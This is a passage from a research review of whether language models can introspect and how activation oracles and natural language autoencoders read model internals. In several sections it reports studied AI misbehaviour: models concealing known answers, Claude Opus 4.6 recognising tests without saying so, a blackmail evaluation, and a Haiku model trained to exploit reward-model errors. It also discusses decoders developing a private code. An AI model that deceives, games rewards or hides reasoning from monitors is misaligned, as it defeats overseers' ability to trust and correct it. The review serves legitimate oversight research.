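In the second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared the models' original judgements of their own temperature with predictions based only on the sentence and a description of the prompt. Some predictions came from the model that had written the sentence, and others came from a different model. Neither the original judgements nor the predictions beat guessing, and the original judgements were no more accurate than another model's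 predictions.

The study that Song and colleagues ran in June 2025 is a fair demonstration that a report can look introspective and carry no special information, but it is weak evidence about models in general. Everyone performed at chance, so the comparison shows that the model had no advantage on this task, but the model was not compared with anyone who did well. The activations also don't contain the temperature and could reflect it only through the words already chosen, so a failure to report it is little evidence about states they do contain, such as confidence. The study was also small, and developers have long since replaced the models it tested.

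They claimed no more than this, noting that larger or better models might introspect and citing Binder and colleagues' results with fine-tuned models as evidence of privileged access. Two of the four, Lederman and Mahowald, went further in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which describes Lindsey's concept-injection experiment as a demonstration of privileged access. A model can evidently meet the stricter definition. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

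### Philosophical objections

Some philosophers think that even a causal link or an advantage over outsiders would not be enough. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises three objections to the lightweight conception, a category in which she includes Comșa and Shanahan's definition and a related one by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish.

Zakharova argues first that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject who persists through it. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she points out that each turn of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only the transcript connects one turn with the next. A fictional character's diary can be full of introspection without anyone introspecting. Even philosophers who don't posit a substantial self, such as Derek Parfit, require the right kind of causal connection between a person's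 earlier and later mental states. Zakharova doubts that rereading a transcript is such a connection.

Comșa and Shanahan saw a version of this problem, since one model can take over another's conversation and continue it as if it had been there from the start, so they kept each of their tests within a single reply. Zakharova herself allows that a subject that exists for only one pass through the layers might conceivably introspect. The key-value store can also connect one turn with the next, in addition to the transcript. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts in the first turn, the store carried a trace of them into the second. This connection is rather fragile, because the trace would vanish if the program rebuilt the store from the text. Whether it is enough for a subject is a question about personal identity, which an operator who only wants to know whether a report is accurate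 can leave open.

Her second objection concerns whose state the report describes. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that a person who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, because it would reason the same way if the sentence had come from another system. Song and colleagues' second study supports this point.

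The objection works against self-reports that rest on public text, but not obviously against all self-reports. On Gareth Evans's account, which Zakharova discusses, a judgement is immune to error through misidentification if it comes through a channel that carries information only about oneself, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. Attention might be such a channel, since in normal operation a model retrieves only keys and values that it has computed itself. Judgements about authorship would still not be immune, because Claude became more likely to accept the planted word "bread" as its own when Lindsey changed its earlier activations.

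Zakharova's third objection is that the lightweight conception confuses introspection with self-regulation. For Kammerer and Frankish, a system introspects when it represents its current mental states and can use those representations to guide what it does. A smart heating system monitors its own thermostats, adjusts room temperatures and sends reports to the owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Zakharova replies that they don't require the system to represent its states as mental, so the mechanism could be exactly the same in both cases.

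This seems to be her hardest objection for defenders of the lightweight conception to answer. They could accept that introspection is common and easy to achieve, and ask how accurate or useful it is in a given system. Otherwise they need a further condition. Song and colleagues' definition has one that excludes the heating system, because anyone with a thermometer can learn a room's temperature just as easily. But a model with a very efficient shortcut to the value of a single neuron would still meet the definition. Song and colleagues suggest excluding such low-level states, while Singh and colleagues would also require evidence that the system represents the state it reports as well as using it.

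## The case for reading weights and activations from outside

Anyone who runs a language model already has access to every activation behind its answers, so they could skip self-reports and work on better tools for reading the model directly. Arguments over what counts as introspection would then matter less.

Few researchers would give up self-reports altogether, but several groups are building tools to read weights and activations from outside. In the essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce proposes training an AI assistant extensively on a task that can't be done well without learning something about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effects of interventions. Developers would then make what the assistant has learned available to people. Steinhardt thinks the assistant would probably be superhuman at understanding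 the one model it was built for.

### Reasons not to ask

Reading a model's activations, unlike questioning it about itself, does not require an operator to assume that it answers honestly. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted Gemma 2 9B to conceal answers that it knew, and recovered the concealed answer from its activations 85 per cent of the time. On items the model did not know, the same method succeeded 25 to 32 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. With data from only ten questions that the model could answer, the method still reached 82 per cent.

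Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a follow-up question lets a model go back over the whole conversation and combine clues that it had not combined when it first answered. An activation saved during the first answer records the model's state before the follow-up question.

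The operator can measure saved activations repeatedly without disturbing the run, and a probe gives the same score each time because it is a fixed formula. However, reproducing the run exactly requires control of the numerical environment, and decoders that produce text usually sample it, so their output varies.

Finally, an operator can test a reading by changing the features it identifies, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped the Texas features for California ones. A self-report can't be tested this way, because editing the sentence "I was thinking of Texas" doesn't change the computation that came before it.

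### Activation oracles

A probe reads one property, chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers any question about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four target models to serve as oracles.

The operator first runs the target on some text and saves a number of activation vectors from one layer. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the text. Instead, after its second layer, the program adds each saved vector to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder. If h is the oracle's own vector there, v is the saved one and ‖·‖ stands for length, the result is

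h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so vectors from any layer arrive at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone it had to adopt, paired with activations from its conversation with a user. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the stretch of text that the activations came from. Any text can be used for this task without labeling, because it already contains the answers. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model.

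They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each been trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. With a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. Methods that only prompt the model did no better on two of the three kinds of secret, but did better on the third.

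In another test, the target had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to name facts such as a person's favourite food from the target's activations on a sentence that gave only the person's name. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of an open model was right about 5 per cent of the time.

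These accuracies are low, but the design is good. The oracles had learned only from the original models, and the secrets were in the weights of the fine-tuned versions and nowhere in the text. An oracle that does better than guessing must therefore have got information from the activations.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts this design by making the decoder pass the activations through a small set of active concepts before it answers. A reader can then see which concepts the answer is based on.

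### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and for most questions about activations nobody knows the answer. The natural language autoencoder gets round this by using the activation itself as the standard of success. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target. A verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

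L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where the verbaliser writes z on the basis of h, and R is the reconstructor.

Training the reconstructor is an ordinary prediction problem, so this error can be used directly to adjust its weights. The verbaliser's words are sampled, so the error cannot pass back through them, and the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

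Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Plain copies of the target produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by fine-tuning both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. That gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method also works outside Anthropic. ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, records a rise from 53 to about 78 per cent over 800 steps.

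The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So far, then, the reconstructions seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code.

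### The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the replies in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

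In a second case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the output supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

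They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and counted the conversation as test-aware if the description of any of these tokens referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, though the cut-off of one token in 50 is arbitrary and the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

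The reconstructor also allows another kind of check, because it can turn an edited description back into a vector. Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line of a couplet with "rabbit" when the first line ended in "grab it", and descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. After steering, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

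In a stronger test, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model accordingly, made it give odd numbers much more often. In the poem, the edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, but that could not explain this result. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on numerical rounding, and it did not seem to appear at all through Anthropic's public service.

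### What the activations leave out

All these successes needed more than access to the weights and activations. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do. A decoder narrows that gap, but it is another large network that nobody fully understands. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

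A decoder can recover only what is in the activations it is given, so researchers have to choose the right ones. The concealed answers in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* were readable only in the middle layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. An autoencoder placed just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned this motive. One placed two-thirds of the way through described individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive.

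Results also depend on which tokens are read. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer conversations than a grader who read what the model had written, because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand usually missed the relevant passage. Reading every token often takes too much computation, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten thousand tokens of conversation.

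Developers can give the decoder more activations as input. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, used a pre-release oracle from Transluce that takes activations from all 64 layers of its target at every position, but not the text. In August 2026 Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce published *Scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models*, which extends the approach to far larger targets. Wider coverage reduces the risk of reading the wrong layer, but it does not by itself make the answers true. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which cites the Transluce work, still warns that decoders can confabulate, though its evidence comes from earlier oracles.

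### Vague and invented answers

The best-known criticism came in March 2026 from Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They tried the released oracles on Qwen models working through ordinary problems, and a grader judged 49.4 per cent of the answers vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which fits nearly any arithmetic problem. More specific answers were often wrong. In one case, the target model was working on arrangements of plates round a table, and the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA".

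An oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that, since most of its training consists of predicting nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and a conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many apparent successes to it. Such answers give no new information to an operator who already has the text.

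To rule this out, they gave puzzles to the target, some complete and some missing a key fact, and had the oracle read the target's activations at the same words in both cases. If the oracle could detect the target's confusion, its answers should have differed, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. However, the researchers report no probe on those activations, so the activations may not have contained the information.

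Their test of sycophancy did include a probe. They used questions where a hint about the user's opinion made Qwen switch its answer. The oracle's AUROC, the chance that it ranked a true case above a false one, was 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on the same data they used to train it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results come from how the answers are scored. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, but scoring it by the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The scoring method doesn't obviously explain Jakkli and colleagues' 0.60, which was already an AUROC, so the difference may lie in the tasks or the models.

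Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They replaced the questions about instructions with questions about what a model would go on to write in its reasoning, chosen so that the answer could not be inferred from the preceding text alone. They also used more of the target's own writing, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. They call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in ease of use substantial, and they still find frequent hallucinations.

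Decoders sample their words, so one easy remedy is to ask repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. When Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word in the hinting game, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. They then took ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. The agreed answers were right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases met this threshold.

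Natural language autoencoders invent details too. One named a source that did not appear in its input, a text about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original. It is much harder to establish whether the same rules hold for claims about a model's unspoken reasoning, which are the claims an operator needs the tool for.

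A newer kind of decoder avoids descriptions. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to take a vector v and write a text that produces a similar vector in the target. The score for a text x is

s(v, x) = max cos(v, h(t)), taken over the tokens t of x,

where h(t) is the target's activation at token t and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Anyone can check the result by running the target on the text. When a judge had to pick the concept behind a steering vector from ten candidates, eight of these texts led to the right choice 95.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 92.8 per cent for an autoencoder's descriptions and 61.4 per cent for the best matches from a large body of existing text.

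The decoder could often name the theme that triggered a planted behaviour, but it never identified a trigger that was a three-digit number. The check confirms only that a text has the right effect on the target, so a person or another model still has to work out what the texts have in common.

### A copy of the target as its reader

A decoder has the role of an outsider, because the operator trains it, chooses what it reads and can run it without the target's cooperation. But the oracles, both halves of the autoencoder and De Schamphelaere and colleagues' text writer all start as copies of the target, so they inherit its representations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute part of their success to models' latent ability to put their own activations into words, which Lindsey tested with injected concepts. A decoder that starts as a copy may be something like a second instance of the target,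 introspecting on a state that the operator has given it.

It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answer is based on the activations it is given or on its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about subjects on which Qwen models give false answers in line with Chinese censorship. The oracle, itself made from Qwen, did at least as well without activations as with them, presumably because its own weights contained the facts.

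The version of Haiku 3.5 that exploited reward models raises the same problem. It had learned about the reward models' errors from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's own training data never mentioned it. But both parts of the autoencoder had started as copies of that model, so the name could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory. The auditors learned something true about the model either way, but they learned what it was representing at that moment only if the name came from the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its own verbaliser shares the target's prior knowledge and does not separate the two sources.

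Karvonen and colleagues' design does separate them, because a copy of the original model does not contain a secret that only the fine-tuned version learned. An operator can also run the decoder with no activations, or with the wrong ones, and see whether the answer changes.

Using a copy of the target as the verbaliser also weakens the claim that outside reading does not depend on honesty, because the copy starts with the target's dispositions as well as its representations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that training for reconstruction rewards a verbaliser for describing everything in the activation, so it may describe content that the target would not disclose. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they have not shown that it holds for a deceptive target. Further training can also add faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles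 with blind spots for particular concepts, which they may fail to report even when the activation contains them. The argument from honesty is strongest for simple probes, which have no dispositions to inherit but can also express the least.

It is still unclear how closely the decoder must be related to the model it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start from an early fine-tuned version of a Claude model, and the resulting autoencoder also seems to work on the pre-trained model and on other versions made from it, though they did not study this carefully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a design by Zhao and colleagues in which one decoder reads models from several families through a small adapter for each. If such adapters work as well as copies, then starting from a copy is mostly a convenience, and outsiders can get the same result with more training.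 *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* instead drops the separate decoder and trains the target itself to answer questions in an observer role.

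## Whether a model predicts its own outputs better than a rival trained on the same data

Researchers can test a claim of privileged access without reading any activations. They record how one model behaves, train both that model and a rival on the record, and check which better predicts the first model's behavior on new prompts. Nisbett and Wilson compared subjects with observers in much the same way, except that here the observer is first trained on the subject's behavior. Binder and colleagues established this design in 2024, and most later studies either extend their experiment or dispute what it shows.

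### The self-prediction experiment

Under this definition, a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M2 may be fine-tuned on the data or given it as examples in its prompt. The definition rules out the training data, and anything a model could infer from it, as the source of the fact, but does not specify how M1 gets at the fact.

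Binder and colleagues use examples to show what counts as introspection. A model that reports that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspecting, because many models can do the multiplication. GPT-4o's statement that it comes from OpenAI probably doesn't count either, since its developers likely put that in its fine-tuning data or prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on the model's training. If the training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, a rival model (M2) trained on the same data could reach the same conclusion. If it included none, the model might have found out by introspection.

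Training M2 on all of M1's training data was impractical, so Binder and colleagues instead trained it on thousands of examples of M1's behaviour, which they assume works roughly as well for this purpose.

For each question, the model reads a prompt and must immediately state some property of the answer it would give, without writing out any reasoning.

| Prompt | What the model has to predict about its answer |
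|---|---|
| Complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" | Its second character |
| Continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 | Whether the number is even or odd |
| Choose the source of the oxygen produced in photosynthesis, from A to D | Whether the choice is one of B and D |
| Decide whether a company should raise its prices | Whether the choice is the more wealth-seeking one |

To score a prediction, the researchers ran the same model on the prompt alone in a separate conversation, with the temperature set to 0 so that it gave its most likely answer.

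They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions with the correct answers. The prompts came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia, lists of countries, lists of colours, school science questions, and two sets of ethical choices, one about wealth and one about power. They held out six others for testing: story sentences, lists of animals, lists of English words, exam questions, and choices about short-term reward and about survival. The properties to predict were the same in training and testing. For example, a model that had learned to give the second character of the next country it would name had to give the second character of the next animal it would name.

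The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Before training, they did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Some of that rise may come from fewer refusals, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error. These figures also average over very different questions, such as whether a number is even or odd and what the third word of a sentence is, so 50 per cent does not represent chance accuracy.

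The comparison with a rival avoids the problem of refusals, since both models have had the same training. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, managed 31.8 per cent. In the reverse pairing, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't come from one model being more capable in general. Self-prediction training slightly changes a model's behaviour, so the researchers trained the rival on the changed behaviour, which helped the rival a little because that was also the behaviour it had to predict.

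GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. Binder and colleagues suspect it was too weak to work out an answer and extract a property from it in one go.

More data would probably not have helped the rivals. When the researchers varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at around 36.2 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for GPT-4 predicting itself.

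### Predicted probabilities and changed behaviour

Two further tests checked whether a model's predictions contain information that was not in its training examples. The first concerned probabilities. In the earlier example of a model that names an animal, the second character of its answer is "a" 70 per cent of the time, because it answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time and "bat" 10 per cent.

The training examples recorded only the model's most likely answer to each prompt. In this case the answer is "cat", so the model would be trained to predict "a". If it learned nothing more, it would predict "a" every time and overstate the probability of "a" by 30 percentage points, whereas a model that can draw on its own probabilities should predict "a" in about 70 per cent of samples.

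The researchers took 1,000 held-out prompts and sampled each model's answers and predictions 20 times at a temperature of 1. They sorted the results into bins by how probable each property really was. With p(b) for the average true probability in bin b, q(b) for the average predicted one and B for the number of bins, the error is

(1/B) Σ |p(b) − q(b)|.

Self-prediction training cut this error from 23.0 to 8.7 for Llama on the second character of animal names, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. The trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers.

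This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the probabilities were not in the training examples. But Llama's advantage, which was clear for first words and second characters, was absent for ethical choices and for questions about which options it would pick. An outsider can also estimate the probabilities by sampling the target 20 times, as the researchers did, but the rival in this comparison had no such samples to learn from.

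In the second test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained only prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions. In the paper's illustration, the model's continuation of "France, Japan, Portugal" changes from Somalia to China, so the correct prediction for the second character changes from "o" to "h". On held-out prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

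So the model had not simply memorised a description of itself during self-prediction training. But models lost the ability to predict themselves when trained on many more than 1,000 examples of the new behaviour. The test also did not include a rival model. Binder and colleagues argue, reasonably, that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they did not check this.

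### Where the advantage disappeared

The models failed on shorter answers as well as on long ones such as stories. GPT-4o predicted even the third word of its own output no better than a rule that always guesses the most common answer.

For one kind of question, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?". Both learned the task, with Llama right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The wording and difficulty of a question may indicate whether a model will give way, in which case a rival can learn the signs as easily as the model itself.

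Self-prediction training also did little to improve self-knowledge in general. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o trained to predict itself scored 0.48, while a version fine-tuned on similar tasks that did not require self-prediction scored 0.49. The only clear gain was on a task where models predict their own next tokens, which is very close to what they had practised. The researchers found no clear improvement in coordinating with copies of the same model, hiding messages in text, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

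Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found similarly narrow gains from fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour. The model's predictions could improve for the behaviour it was trained on, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

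A model may not need much self-knowledge to predict its own outputs. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that works out its answer and reads off its second character would pass Binder and colleagues' test without representing its own processing.

### The similarity objection

Even as a claim about self-prediction, the result has a simpler possible explanation, which is that Binder and colleagues deliberately paired models that behave differently. Suppose Llama would continue a list of animals with "cat" and GPT-4o would continue it with "dog". If GPT-4o is asked for the second letter of Llama's word and bases its prediction partly on its own, it will answer "o" and be wrong. A sister model of Llama, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, would probably also continue with "cat", so it would correctly answer "a" without any access to Llama.

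*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) is built around the objection that a model's statements may predict the behaviour of any model similar to it, and that a model is most similar to itself. Evidence of introspection would therefore have to be a "same model effect", in which a model's statements predict its own behaviour better than similarity alone would explain.

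They looked for one in 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and did no fine-tuning. Their first subject was grammar. Given two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", a model's direct preference is

D = log P(S1) − log P(S2),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each sentence as a string of text. Researchers can calculate this without asking the model anything. To get the stated preference, Q, they prompted the model with questions such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. They used eight phrasings. When a prompt contained both sentences, they also averaged over the two orders, to cancel any bias towards the first option.

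If model A has special access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences Q(A) should follow its own direct preferences D(A) more closely than they follow D(B), even when B is a close relative. The closest relatives in the study were versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in random seed. The next closest pairs were a pre-trained model and the assistant made from it, then other members of the same family, then unrelated models. Song, Mahowald and Hu also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between D(A) and D(B).

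The sentences came from a standard grammar test and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The researchers kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed, since an item that every model gets right can't reveal a difference between them. All the models did better than chance by both methods, so they evidently understood the questions. But their stated and direct preferences were only loosely related, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

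It was also no stronger within a model than between close relatives. Only unrelated models had a significantly lower correlation, by 0.03. To allow for similarity more exactly, Song, Mahowald and Hu fitted the equation

r(Q(A), D(B)) = a + b · r(D(A), D(B)) + c,

where r is a correlation and c depends on how the two models are related, with c = 0 when A and B are the same model. If models had privileged access, c would be negative for every other relationship. For same-family and unrelated pairs it was +0.05, and for the two closest relationships it did not differ significantly from zero. In other words, the models' stated preferences matched their own probabilities no better than their similarity to themselves would predict, and if anything slightly worse.

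Grammar may be hard to introspect on, so the second experiment tested models on which of two words better continues a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct answer, so on those items the two measures could not agree merely because both were right. The result was the same on all four, and it held when the researchers considered only the largest models.

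The comparison with sister models is an excellent control, and Binder and colleagues had nothing like it. But the study is weaker evidence against their claim than its title suggests. The prompts ask about English, not about the model, so a model can do what they ask from general knowledge of grammar, without using its own probabilities. The correlations were also so low that an advantage had little room to appear. Binder and colleagues found that models were poor at self-prediction before being trained for it, so a null result in models without that training is compatible with theirs. Song, Mahowald and Hu accept that another setting, such as one with larger closed models, might give a positive result.

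Lindsey partly agrees with each side. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. On this reading, similarity explains the advantage, because similar models share those abstractions.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

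More recent studies test behaviour that people might actually want a model to explain, such as whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. Their results on privileged access are mostly negative.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine kinds of question. A model might have to estimate how often its code will use a loop, identify which part of a prompt matters most to its answer, or write an edit that would reverse its decision. Raw accuracy can be misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5 per cent of cases, the model can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequencies, and call the difference "skill", so a model with a skill of 0 does no better than the dummy.

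Even strong models make simple mistakes on these questions. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the edit would not change the answer.

Reinforcement learning on questions from about 100 other datasets raised average skill from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.080 to 0.127 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3-8B. Much of the gain came from the models giving more replies that a program could read. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 38 per cent of the improvement in GPT-OSS's raw score, 45 per cent of Llama's and 88 per cent of Qwen's.

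The trained models then predicted each other on a single task, estimating how likely an edit was to change the other model's answer. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Qwen and GPT-OSS, however, each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen's skill at predicting itself was 0.129, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS's skill at predicting itself was 0.125, against 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS.

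Zeng and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no consistent own-model advantage, but neither pair provides much evidence about access. Llama started with far less skill than Qwen, as they point out, so it could have had some special access and still done worse. The Qwen and GPT-OSS result has the same form as Binder and colleagues' result and is open to the same objection, since the two models come from different companies and may just be unlike each other.

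*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner null result. The researchers collected surprising behaviours from models' replies to real users' prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was 15 points or less.

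To test for privileged access, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no self-prediction advantage for similarity to explain.

Together with the "Are you sure?" result, this suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of question. A rival can't tell from a list of animals which animal Llama will name next, so Llama gains from being able to work out its own answer. But a careful reader can often judge the effect of an edit from the text, and a model would have to simulate two whole replies to work it out for itself. The pattern isn't perfect, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an own-model advantage on questions about hints planted in the prompt.

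Free-form explanations also provide contrary evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation of a model's answer helps an observer predict what the model will do in other cases. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Some models had written out their reasoning beforehand and could have drawn on it, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason this way, also had an advantage with their own explanations.

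However, the substitute explanations always came from a different model family. This excludes the rivals most likely to explain the target well, so the result may only show that dissimilar models give worse explanations.

### Tests built on a model's own preferences

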